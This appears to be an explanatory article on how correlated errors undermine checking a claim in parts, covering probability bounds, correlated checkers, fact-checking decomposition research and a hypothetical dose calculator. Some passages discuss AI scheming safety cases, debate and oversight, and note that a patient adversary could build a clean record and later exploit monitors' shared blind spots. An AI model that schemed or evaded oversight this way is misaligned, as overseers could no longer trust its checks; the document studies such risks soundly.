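# Correlated errors among subclaims and the limits of checking a claim in parts

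## What it means to check a claim in parts

Checking a claim in parts means splitting a statement that nobody can judge whole into smaller statements, judging each one, and using the results to judge the original. Fact-checkers, safety engineers and people who supervise AI systems work this way. A well-known weakness of the method is that every smaller statement can pass its check while the original is false. This often happens because the parts, the evidence for them or the people judging them share a flaw.

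One reason to split a claim is that a single piece of evidence rarely covers all of it. *CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, gives the example of a sentence saying that a prime minister announced a $50 billion stimulus and that unemployment fell to 3.8%. Searching for evidence on both halves at once is hard, and systems that split such sentences first have verified them considerably more accurately. Another reason is that the parts may need different experts, since the person who can judge a medical formula often can't read the software that applies it. Some claims are also too big to inspect directly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work with one such claim, that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". People can at least start on its two halves, which are that the system would give no extra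 help to attackers using conventional methods and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the record of splitting claims as mixed, because splitting adds noise and can make later checking harder.

### Four terms

The *top claim* is the statement to be settled, and the *subclaims* are the smaller statements it is split into. A *checker* is a person, program or AI model that judges a subclaim. The *combination rule* turns the verdicts on the subclaims into a verdict on the top claim.

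People tend not to write down the rule for combining a claim's parts. In *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for stricter safety arguments, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recall that in some early safety arguments the lines between a claim and its parts only showed how the argument was laid out, and did not mean that the parts implied the claim.

The most common rule is "all must be true". *TRUST Agents* (2026) describes a fact-checking system built from several AI models, one of which writes the rule as a logical formula. For "The policy reduced unemployment and increased wages in 2024", the sentence is true under the formula only if every required part is true. Other sentences need formulas with "or" or "if", and when the model can't produce a valid split, the system checks the sentence whole. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies "all must be true" to step-by-step reasoning, where one wrong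 step makes the whole chain wrong, but notes that the rule fails when a later step can correct an earlier one.

A rule also holds only under certain conditions. According to *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), the international standard ISO/IEC 15026 defines inference as deriving a claim from a list of subclaims "under a specified context". In the example that follows, the problem is in the context.

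### The dose calculator

The following example is hypothetical, but the mistake in it is common. A hospital has a program that recommends a dose based on the drug and the patient's weight. The top claim is that the program never recommends a dangerous dose. Nobody can test the program for every drug and every possible patient, so the hospital splits the claim into five subclaims and requires all five to be true.

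| Subclaim | How the hospital checks it | Where kilograms come in |
|---|---|---|
| The formula is right | A pharmacist compares it with a reference book | The book gives doses per kilogram |
| The code follows the formula | A programmer reads the two side by side | Both treat the weight as a number of kilograms |
| The tests pass | A program runs made-up patients through the calculator | The test writer gave them all weights in kilograms |
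| Past patient records give sensible doses | An analyst feeds in old records and looks for odd results | The analyst reads every weight as kilograms |
| Two reviewers approve | Two senior clinicians read the file | Both work on wards where the scales show kilograms |

All five pass. But one outlying clinic records weights in pounds. When a 20 kg child is weighed there, the nurse types 44, and the calculator treats this as 44 kg. For a drug that the hospital gives at 15 mg per kilogram, it recommends 660 mg instead of the correct 300 mg.

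The old records don't reveal the mistake, because 44 is an ordinary weight in kilograms for an older child, and 660 mg is the right dose for that child. The Emergency Nurses Association says in a draft position statement, *Weighing All Patients in Kilograms* (2025), that many systems in real hospitals give no alert when a weight in pounds looks plausible as a number. Tighter limits can trigger too many alerts. *Using a computerized provider order entry system*, an account of dosing software for children, describes a hospital where illness had left many patients extremely light and a growing number of others were obese. Alerts had to allow for both groups without going off so often that prescribers stopped heeding them.

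The pounds clinic is realistic too. The same position statement cites a 2022 survey in which fewer than 60% of hospitals recorded adult weights in kilograms only. In *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights*, Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger (2016) reviewed 1,291 weight-related reports from Pennsylvania and found confusion between pounds and kilograms in 300 of them. In one case, a physician entered 160 pounds as 160 kg. The pharmacy mixed a clot-dissolving drug for that weight, and the nurses didn't catch the error because they verified the dose against the same wrong weight. The patient received about 15.6 mg too much and haemorrhaged.

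### Four ways for good checks to give a bad verdict

The pounds clinic shows one way that checking a claim in parts can go wrong, and small changes to the example give three more. We should distinguish them because they need different fixes.

Suppose first that every clinic uses kilograms, but the pharmacist misreads the reference book and approves 15 mg per kilogram instead of 10. The programmer confirms that the code matches the formula. The tester works out the expected doses from the same formula, and the tests pass. The programmer and tester have made no mistakes, but the hospital counts three agreeing results when only the pharmacist checked the formula itself, and that check was wrong. This is *inferential dependence*, in which one subclaim takes another as its premise, so an error in the premise carries into the subclaim that relies on it.

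Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call the inherited kind an "accumulation error", meaning a step that is valid in isolation but rests on at least one wrong premise. A "native error" is a mistake in the step itself. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long data analyses, has a category similar to accumulation errors. A grader may blame an earlier mistake only if the later task used the faulty result and correcting that result would make the answer right or close to right. The pharmacist's slip meets this test, because correcting the formula and redoing the work that relied on it fixes the doses.

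The pounds clinic is different. The formula is correct, and redoing any one of the five checks wouldn't change the other four, but all five assume that weights are in kilograms, which isn't on the list. That assumption is a *shared cause*, meaning one fact, source or assumption whose failure makes several subclaims or checks fail together. Shared causes are hard to see on paper because people usually draw these arguments as trees, with subclaims branching below the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of x/y, which makes sense only if y isn't zero. Someone may establish that in one place and then rely on it in many others, and the argument is then no longer a tree. In the same way, all five branches of the clinic's argument depend on the kilogram assumption.

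In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine a research example in which ten papers each give evidence that a new AI model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Anyone who treats the ten as independent will conclude that scheming is unlikely. But if all ten rest on the same assumed theory of how such models behave, the real probability of scheming is much higher, and a reader could check every paper without finding a mistake.

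A *shared blind spot* is a kind of error that several checkers all miss. Suppose the calculator rounds weights to the nearest kilogram. This hardly matters for an adult, but a premature baby weighing 1.5 kg would be dosed as if it weighed 2 kg and get a third more of the drug than it should. Both reviewers treat adults, and neither thinks to test a very small patient. A third reviewer from the same ward would probably miss the error too.

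Checkers can also pick up blind spots from each other. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the observed doses. In 92.5% of these, the first nurse had already shared information that could sway the second, and only 36 doses, or 1%, got an independent check. Among the doses that required double-checking, it was not significantly associated with fewer errors, but the 36 independent checks were far too few to judge whether independent checking works. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of 14 studies, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also warn that a second check tends to confirm the first unless it is truly independent.

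A second, independent check helps, but less than one might hope. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial from March 2026, planted errors in simulated medication rounds. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of them, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses were independent, pairs should have caught roughly 89%. Shared blind spots may explain part of the shortfall, but some of it seems to come from nurses checking less carefully in pairs. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they went first in a pair, and for them the second check brought no significant gain.

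Finally, suppose every clinic has metric scales, the formula and the rounding are correct, and a reviewer who treats newborns has joined. All five subclaims are now true, but the top claim can still be false. Some drugs need a lower dose when a patient's kidneys are failing, and none of the subclaims covers kidney function. The fault here is in the combination rule, because the subclaims together are not enough to establish the top claim.

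Safety engineers guard against this with a *side-claim*, an extra statement explaining why the subclaims are enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires one for every split unless the subclaims logically imply the claim above them. Barrett and colleagues show how easy it is to miss a gap. In their example, the main claim is that a company would need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline. Three subclaims cover the activities involved, but they imply the seven-day limit only if the company carries out those activities one after another with no delay in between. Someone has to state that assumption and defend it.

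Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming ran into the same difficulty. DeepMind argued that the model would need both the stealth of a top human and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed it lacked one or the other. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on the argument for three months, found the first premise unestablished. They cite two failures that took no stealth, the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in 2024 and the bad code that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012.

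The examples are imperfect because both were accidents, and the Knight loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers set as a mark of severe harm. Still, they show that ordinary oversight can let a very costly change through. DeepMind had offered little more than an analogy with human employees to support the opposite view, and better tests of the model's stealth would not have supplied the missing evidence.

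*SoK* found no criterion in the literature it surveyed for when breaking a claim into small pieces preserves its truth.

The same error can also count as a different one of the four failures, depending on how a subclaim is read. Read literally, "the tests pass" is true in the hospital with the pounds clinic, and the fault lies in a combination rule that leaves out units. If the hospital takes the same words to mean "the calculator works for our patients", the subclaim is false, and so are several others, for one shared reason. Either way, the hospital has to add "every clinic records weights in kilograms" as a separate subclaim, and someone has to check the scales.

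### Where AI supervision relies on parts

AI systems now produce arguments, code and research that people struggle to judge as a whole, and several methods of supervising them depend on judging pieces. *Process supervision* trains or grades an AI model on each step of its reasoning rather than only on its final answer, so it needs a checker who can tell whether a single step is sound. *Recursive reward modelling* trains AI helpers to help people evaluate a stronger AI and repeats this level by level, so the evaluations must break down into pieces that people can manage with that help. In *debate*, two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides by looking at a small part of the argument, which works only if the verdict on that part settles the rest of the argument.

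Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods are ready for the hardest uses, such as deciding whether a new AI system is safe to deploy. Most of these methods assume that the pieces are easy to put back together. A safety assessment has to combine many uncertain findings that depend on each other in complicated ways, and they see no satisfactory method for that yet. They still think splitting is worthwhile wherever people can judge the pieces more reliably than the whole, but they leave open how much of alignment research, the work of making AI systems safe to deploy, meets that condition.

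## How dependence changes the probability of error

Checking every part of a claim often gives a probability for each part, such as 95%. This is a *marginal probability*, the probability of one event regardless of the others. The chance that the top claim is true depends on the *joint distribution*, the probabilities of every combination of outcomes. Many joint distributions have the same marginal probabilities, so if ten parts each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true can be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

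### When every subclaim must be true

Suppose a top claim needs ten subclaims, each 95% likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If they are not independent, it can be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely scenarios, and each of ten subclaims is false in five of them. If no two subclaims are ever false in the same scenario, at least one is false in 50 scenarios, and all ten are true in the other 50. If all ten are false in the same five scenarios, they are all true in the other 95. The number of scenarios in which all ten are true can't be lower than 50, because ten sets of five scenarios can't cover more than 50, and it can't be higher than 95, because any single subclaim already rules out five.

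These limits are the *Fréchet bounds*. For m subclaims with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, they are:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest of the p's

The lower bound is zero whenever the average probability is at or below 1 − 1/m, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out. It is therefore zero for four subclaims at 75% each, and also for twenty at 95% each. Guaranteeing 95% for ten subclaims, however they depend on each other, requires 99.5% for each one, so that the ten chances of failure add up to no more than 5%.

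When subclaims are very reliable, multiplying their probabilities can only slightly overstate the probability that the top claim is true. Ten subclaims at 99% each give 90.4% if they are independent and 90% in the worst case. The product can be too low by a larger margin, because if the subclaims tend to be false together, their failures are concentrated in fewer scenarios and the top claim is more likely to be true than it would be under independence.

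That is consistent with the dose calculator example, where a shared assumption about kilograms made the whole claim wrong. The two seem to conflict only if the multiplication is done incorrectly.

### Multiplying correctly

The *chain rule* of probability holds for any events, dependent or not:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

So multiplying is exact as long as each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier parts being true.

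In their broad sense, the hospital's five subclaims each mean that the calculator works for the hospital's own patients, so all five are false if any clinic weighs in pounds. If there is a 4% chance of such a clinic, and each subclaim also has a separate 1% chance of being false, then each is about 95% likely to be true. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 77%. With the chain rule, the first factor is still 95%, but if the first subclaim is true, no clinic uses pounds, and each of the other four has only its own 1% risk. The result is 0.95 × 0.99⁴, or about 91%.

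Suppose nobody at the hospital has considered that a clinic might use pounds. The staff would put each subclaim at 99%, multiply, and get 95%. All five figures assume kilograms, so the product leaves out the 96% chance that every clinic uses them. Including it would lower the answer by only four points. But if the chance of a pounds clinic were 30%, the right answer would be about 67%, and the staff would still say 95%. When people leave a shared cause of error out of their estimates, they overestimate the chance that all the subclaims are true. Once every estimate accounts for the cause, the correlation it creates makes that chance higher than the product of the estimates.

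Most testing doesn't supply the conditional figures. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, makes this point about AI systems that work in stages, which a vendor may certify separately. If each stage fails at most 5% of the time overall, all ten stages of a system are guaranteed to succeed together only 50% of the time. If each stage fails at most 5% of the time when all the earlier ones have succeeded, the guarantee rises to about 60%, even without assuming independence.

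A person estimating by judgment can do this by asking "if everything so far is true, how likely is the next part?" and writing down the answer. The question is about earlier parts being true, which is a stronger condition than their having passed a check. The order doesn't affect the exact result, but it makes sense to start with whatever the other parts rely on, such as the units.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

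A natural shortcut is to look at the subclaims two at a time and, if no pair seems related, to treat the whole group as independent. This doesn't work. Toss two fair coins and consider three statements:

- A: the first coin lands heads.
- B: the second coin lands heads.
- C: exactly one of A and B is true.

Suppose two fair coins are tossed. Statement A is that the first lands heads, B is that the second lands heads, and C is that they land on different sides. Each statement is true half the time, and any two are independent. For example, A and C are both true only when the coins land heads and then tails, which happens a quarter of the time, just as it would for unrelated statements. But the three can never all be true, because C is false whenever A and B are both true. Multiplying their individual probabilities gives 12.5%, while the chain rule, which uses the probability of C given A and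 B, gives the correct answer of zero.

Knowing exactly how often each stage fails, and how often each pair fails together, doesn't determine how often all the stages succeed. Li constructs two cases with three stages that each fail half the time, where any two fail together 27% of the time, a correlation of 0.08. All three stages succeed 27% of the time in one case and 4% in the other, compared with 12.5% if the stages were independent. So the rule that positive correlation helps an "all must be true" claim doesn't always hold for three or more subclaims, even when every pair is positively correlated.

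Li also warns against adding up the failure probabilities and subtracting the overlap of every pair (the probability that both fail), because the result can be too low. If three stages always fail together, 5% of the time, this gives 15% − 15% = 0%, when the real risk is 5%. A safe upper bound subtracts only enough overlaps to link the stages into a tree, which for ten stages means nine pairs. If ten subclaims are each false 5% of the time and every pair is false together 2% of the time, the chance that at least one is false is at most 50% − 9 × 2% = 32%. This raises the lower bound on the probability that the top claim is true from 50% to 68%.

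Data on larger groups can further raise the guaranteed minimum success rate. For a pipeline of four AI stages, Bhardwaj and colleagues could guarantee a success rate of only about 25% from data on single stages and pairs. Adding data on how often three stages succeeded together raised that minimum to 41%.

A statistical model can fit the data on pairs exactly and still give the wrong probability that all the components succeed. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example in which three components each succeed 60% of the time and any two both succeed 46.5% of the time. A standard reliability model puts the chance of all three succeeding at 39.2%, but another joint distribution with the same single and pairwise probabilities puts it at 33.0%. More data on single components and pairs would narrow the error bars around 39.2% even if the true value were 33.0%.

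### When checks back each other up

In the opposite situation, redundancy, several checkers examine the same subclaim, or several lines of evidence support it, in the hope that one will be right when another is wrong. Correlated errors seriously weaken this protection because they make the checkers or lines of evidence more likely to be wrong together.

For two checkers who are each wrong with probability q, the chance that both are wrong is:

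P(both wrong) = q² + r × q(1 − q)

The correlation r between two stages' errors is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. In Li's example, each stage fails 5% of the time. If they fail independently, at least one fails 9.75% of the time and both fail 0.25% of the time. With a correlation of about 0.3, at least one fails 8.3% of the time and both fail 1.67% of the time. The correlation therefore makes a chain, which fails if either stage fails, about 15% less likely to fail, but it makes a backup system, which fails only if both stages fail, nearly seven times as likely to fail.

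One project can contain both arrangements. The hospital needs all five subclaims to be true, so it can tolerate overlap between their failures. But it also has two clinicians read the same file so that one can catch what the other misses, which doesn't work when both make the same error.

The effect grows with the size of the panel. Suppose nine checkers judge one subclaim, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If they err independently, five or more are wrong only about 0.09% of the time. The Condorcet jury theorem, an 18th-century result about voting, holds that when voters are independent, equally accurate and better than chance, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows and approaches certainty.

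Now suppose a single shared blind spot causes every error. In 10% of cases all nine checkers are wrong, and in the rest all nine are right. Each checker is still wrong 10% of the time, but so is the majority, and adding more checkers with the same blind spot would not help. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, uses this construction to challenge a theorem about AI debate that assumes independent evidence.

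Agreement is also much weaker evidence when the checkers share the blind spot. If checkers err equally often in both directions, agreement among nine independent ones multiplies the odds in favour of their verdict by 9⁹, or about 387 million. With the shared blind spot, it multiplies the odds by nine, the same as a single checker's verdict.

Most panels are somewhere in between. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, analyses a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the copying probability, because two votes are linked only when both voters copy. Applied to the nine checkers, the model gives these results:

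| How often each checker copies | Correlation r | Majority of nine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.09% |
| 30% of the time | 0.09 | 2.1% |
| 50% of the time | 0.25 | 6.2% |
| Always | 1 | 10% |

A correlation of 0.09 sounds negligible, and it makes the majority wrong more than 20 times as often.

Adding checkers would correct the leader's errors if checkers copy the leader 30% of the time, but not if they copy 50% of the time. When the leader is wrong and checkers copy 30% of the time, each checker is wrong with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%, so a large enough panel still outvotes the error. At 50% copying, that probability rises to 55%, and a large panel repeats nearly all of the leader's errors. The probability reaches 50% at about 44% copying, which agrees with the condition in the jury theorem that Karge uses.

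### The effective number of checks

The *effective number of checks* is the number of independent checks that would give as much information as a given set of correlated ones. It comes from comparing variances.

Score each of k checkers 1 when wrong and 0 when right. Each score has variance v = q(1 − q), and if the average correlation between pairs is r, the average covariance is rv. The mean of the k scores adds up k variances and k(k − 1) covariances and divides by k²:

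variance of the mean = v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For n independent checkers it would be v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

As the number of checkers, k, grows, the number of independent checkers they are worth approaches 1/r but never exceeds it, as long as the correlation r stays the same and is above zero. With r = 0.1, nine checkers are worth five independent ones, and adding more can never bring the total above ten. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about two independent judges.

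Before there were AI judges, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied sources that each estimate a quantity with some error, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They too found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and they described the upper limits as "remarkably low".

If each nurse in a pair had been as careful as a nurse working alone, the results of the double-checking trial would imply a correlation of about 0.49 between the two nurses' errors, and two nurses would count as 1.3 independent checkers. The true correlation is probably lower, since the paired nurses seem to have been less careful.

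The formula for the effective number describes the variance of an average, so a panel with an effective number of three can have a different error rate from three independent checkers. In the table above, the nine checkers who copy half the time have an effective number of exactly three. Their majority is wrong 6.2% of the time, while the majority of three independent checkers who are each wrong 10% of the time is wrong 2.8% of the time. The effective number is useful for showing that a tenth or twentieth checker adds little, but using it in the voting calculation can make a panel look safer than it is.

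### The worst case for a large panel

The copying model showed that a large panel's error rate depends on how the correlation arises, but q and r alone are enough to calculate an upper bound on that rate.

Let M be the share of a very large panel that is wrong about a given subclaim. M has mean q and, by the variance formula above, variance close to rq(1 − q). The majority is wrong when M reaches one half, which is ½ − q above its mean.

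*Cantelli's inequality* limits how often that can happen. A quantity with variance s² exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most s² / (s² + t²). (To prove it, note that for any positive u the probability is at most (s² + u²) / (t + u)², and choose u = s²/t, which makes this smallest.) Putting in the panel's numbers gives:

P(majority wrong) ≤ rq(1 − q) / (rq(1 − q) + (½ − q)²)

With q and r both at 0.1, that is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.16), or about 5%. For checkers who are each wrong 10% of the time, other correlations give:

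| Correlation r | Nine checkers count as | Any number count as at most | Worst case for a large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 20 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 5.3% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 4 | 12.3% |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 18.4% |

For a small panel, replacing r in the formula with 1 divided by the effective number gives a ceiling that is valid but often far too pessimistic.

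The last figures in the table are above 10%, so a majority can be wrong more often than any of its members. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* also uses Cantelli's inequality, but it isn't quite right to present the blind spot that fools everyone as the extreme case for whatever correlation exists. A majority verdict fails once just over half the panel is wrong, and further errors in the same case do no more harm. The worst panel with q = r = 0.1 has a blind spot that fools about half its members in 5.3% of cases, and in all other cases about 8% of them are wrong.

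At q = 0.1, a panel can reach the formula's ceiling only while r is below about 0.44. At that correlation, the worst case is a 20% error rate, which occurs when a blind spot causes half the panel to err in a fifth of all cases and there are no other errors. At higher correlations, the ceiling is still valid but too high. At r = 1, the formula gives 36%, although a panel whose members always err together is wrong only 10% of the time.

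### Why testing checkers one at a time misses the problem

All these results depend on r, but testing checkers separately measures only q. If nine checkers with q = 0.1 are each tested on a different set of a thousand claims with known answers, each will get about a hundred wrong, whether they err independently or share one blind spot. But a majority of the nine would be wrong 0.09% of the time if their errors are independent, and 10% of the time if they share the blind spot.

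Estimating r requires having the checkers judge the same cases and recording which ones each checker gets wrong. Two checkers that are each wrong on 10% of cases should both be wrong on 1% of cases if their errors are independent, 1.9% if r is 0.1, and 10% if r is 1.

Detecting small correlations takes a lot of data. By Li's formula, if joint misses happen 1.9% of the time, a tester needs about 160 shared cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A single joint miss is weak evidence of correlation, since independent checkers produce them too. Distinguishing a joint-miss rate of 1.9% from one of 1% takes around a thousand cases for a single pair of checkers, though pooling many pairs helps. More accurate checkers are harder to test this way. If each is wrong only 1% of the time and r is still 0.1, a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint miss requires about 2,700 cases.

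The design of a test can also make errors look more or less correlated than they are. Li at first found an average correlation of 0.78 between two stages of a system that classifies attacks on computer networks, but the correct answers for the second stage were just those for the first under another name. With a separate second task, the average fell to 0.30. The opposite mistake is probably harder to notice. If no test case involves a clinic that weighs patients in pounds, checkers who would all miss that problem will look independent.

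The forum post suggests estimating r from a long record of past cases and not relying on a majority when the Cantelli ceiling is too high. That seems sensible when the new cases resemble the old ones. It is much weaker against someone who chooses the evidence because, as the post acknowledges, a patient adversary could build up a clean record and exploit the blind spot later.

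## Splitting a text into claims and keeping their links

The first practical step is to split the text into claims. Researchers have studied this step most in automated fact-checking, where a careless split often makes checking worse because it cuts the links between claims.

### From text to verdict

A typical system takes a biography, a news item or a chatbot's answer and works in five steps:

1. Extract *atomic claims*, short statements that each carry one piece of information.
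2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone.
3. Search for evidence on each claim.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports it.
5. Combine the verdicts.

The second step matters because splitting can separate a claim from the context needed to check it. In an example from *CREDENCE*, one claim is that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and the next is that "He" received a Nobel Prize in 1921. Nobody can check the second claim without the first, so the system flags the pronoun and replaces it with the name.

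Much of this work builds on *FActScore* (2023), by Min, Krishna and colleagues, which scores a text by the percentage of its atomic claims that a chosen source supports. People checked AI-written biographies against Wikipedia, and the ChatGPT of the time scored 58%. Whole sentences were too coarse to score because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

The score gives every claim equal weight, so a biography with 29 correct details and one disastrous error gets 97%. It also ignores links between claims, although Min and colleagues found signs of them. Accuracy fell towards the end of the biographies, probably in part because early errors led to later ones. Annotators also set some claims aside as irrelevant because they depended on an earlier, unsupported claim.

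### What splitting gains and costs

The same split can help one checker and hurt another. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested this on claims from Wikipedia, using balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing gives 50%). FActScore's way of splitting raised a weak checker from 54.8% to 56.9% but lowered a stronger one from 80.0% to 71.1%. They argue that short claims are easier to judge, but each extra claim brings another search and another chance of error. A strong checker could already handle most of the whole claims, so splitting adds errors with little benefit.

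One study sorts splitting errors into four types: leaving out context, leaving a claim ambiguous, splitting too finely, and changing the meaning. Lost context includes words such as "because" and "although", which show how two facts relate. FActScore's splitter tended to split too finely, while another that extracts only checkable claims tended to drop context. Having a model review the split for these errors raised the score on one set of chatbot answers from 57.9% to 67.0%, though checking those answers unsplit already gave 65.3%. On political claims, the review added only half a point.

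Putting context back causes trouble of its own. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, use a false biography that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. The score for that one sentence depends on the order of the steps:

| Method | Resulting claims | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | He was a director; he worked in 1930s cinema; he was highly influential in directing | 2 of 3 |
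| Split, then add context | The same three, each now mentioning the 1930s | 0 of 3 |
| Add context, then split | Three similar claims, plus one saying that Tarantino is an American filmmaker | 3 of 4 |

In the second row, the false date makes every claim false. In the third, a fact that the biography has already stated is credited again. Wanner and colleagues suggest showing the checker both the short claim and its fuller version, and asking only about the short one. On biographies from 12 language models, the average score was 33% with splitting alone and between 42% and 62% with their method, depending on which context the checker was given. The biographies were the same each time, so a higher score doesn't mean a better method, and "62% of the claims are supported" means little unless the reader knows how the system made the claims.

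The evidence also has to fit the claims. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 subclaims. Annotators labelled each subclaim true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. A language model then tried to tell the true rumours from the false ones. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed cases and false alarms.

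| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated after each | 0.587 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Subclaims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Only the third row shows a clear improvement, and in that setup people picked the evidence and supplied the correct label for every subclaim. When the model used its own predicted labels, F1 fell to 0.596 with matched evidence and to 0.434 with repeated evidence. On MMM-Fact, a larger collection where nobody had matched evidence to subclaims or labelled the subclaims, splitting lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

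Akhter and colleagues also conclude that a checker does less damage by answering "unverified" than by guessing, but their evidence is indirect. A checker that abstained on 35% of subclaims was much worse at labelling them than one that abstained on 16%, yet with matched evidence its labels led to nearly the same final score, 0.584 against 0.596. Results for the checker that abstained more also varied a lot between runs.

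A system can also split a claim into parts and then check the evidence against the whole claim. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, divided claims into who, what, when, where, why and how. In the worst case, this cut a model's accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%. When the model then compared the evidence it had collected with the full claim, its accuracy rose to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where splitting had lowered accuracy, this step recovered about half of the loss.

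It is less reliable against what Dey and Collomosse call patchwork. Suppose the claim is that a minister opened a bridge in Leeds in 2019. One article reports that the minister opened a bridge in York, and another reports that Leeds got a new bridge in 2019. Every part of the claim has support, but neither article reports that the minister opened the Leeds bridge. To catch such cases, Dey and Collomosse added a step that looks for a short passage supporting the entire claim and can overturn the verdict if the support is weak.

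Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, tried to keep the links from the start by having their splitter name the relations in a sentence, such as cause, time or comparison, before dividing it. After training, the splitter led to an F1 of 71.8% with about 8 claims on average, compared with 65.5% and about 23 claims for FActScore's splitter. Most of the credit probably belongs to the training, which rewarded splits that led the checker to the right verdict. The same instructions without training gave 69.2%, slightly less than an existing method that doesn't name relations.

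### True statements that mislead together

A text can mislead even when it is split cleanly and every verdict is right, because readers infer more than the sentences state. *SoK* warns that a split may preserve a text's truth but still lose what the text implies.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. A retelling that puts the outing with John first suggests that it provoked the violence. All the events happened, but the new order shifts the blame onto Amy.

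Their benchmark, MontageLie, has 1,303 such cases made from recaps of television episodes and summaries of books. A language model broke each true summary into events. The researchers shuffled the events by a set amount, and the model wrote a fluent story in the new order. A good checker should score the true summary higher than the shuffled one. The benchmark measures the chance that a checker does this for a randomly chosen pair, and guessing gives 50%.

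FActScore got 50.5%. A stronger checker would hardly help, because the individual claims are true and only their order is false. GPT-4o mini, reading the whole text, did best among the existing methods with 64.2%. Zheng and colleagues then built a checker that judges the claims separately but also compares the order of events in the text with the order in the source, and lowers the score for every pair that is reversed. It reached 65.3%, which is 14.8 percentage points above FActScore but only 1.1 above GPT-4o mini. Newer models may well do better at reading the whole text. The order check also addresses only one kind of error, since a text can keep its events in order and still mislead by leaving something out.

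### Keeping a claim only with what it rests on

In a proof, the links between claims are part of what makes it correct. The standard proof that the square root of 2 is irrational (not a ratio of whole numbers) goes like this:

1. Suppose √2 = p/q, where p and q are whole numbers with no common factor.
2. Then p² = 2q².
3. So p² is even.
4. So p is even, and we can write p = 2k.
5. Putting this into step 2 gives q² = 2k², so q is even too.
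6. Now p and q share the factor 2, which contradicts step 1.
7. So √2 is irrational.

Checking these steps one at a time works poorly. Step 1 is false on its own, since no such p and q exist, but it is a good assumption to start from. Step 3 is neither true nor false until we know what p is. Step 7 is a standard textbook result, so it would pass even if the rest of the proof were nonsense.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard. An ordered list of claims is *coherently factual* if each claim is deducible from the claims before it, the question, and background facts that the reader may take for granted. Which facts count as background depends on the question. The irrationality of √2 can be assumed in most problems, but not in a proof that √2 is irrational. The paper leaves "deducible" undefined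 because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild.

To apply the standard, they draw a graph with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rest on it. In the proof, arrows lead from step 2 to steps 3 and 5, and from steps 1, 4 and 5 to step 6. The *ancestors* of a claim are all the claims from which a path of arrows leads to it. The graph may not contain loops, and a filter may keep a claim only if it also keeps all its ancestors.

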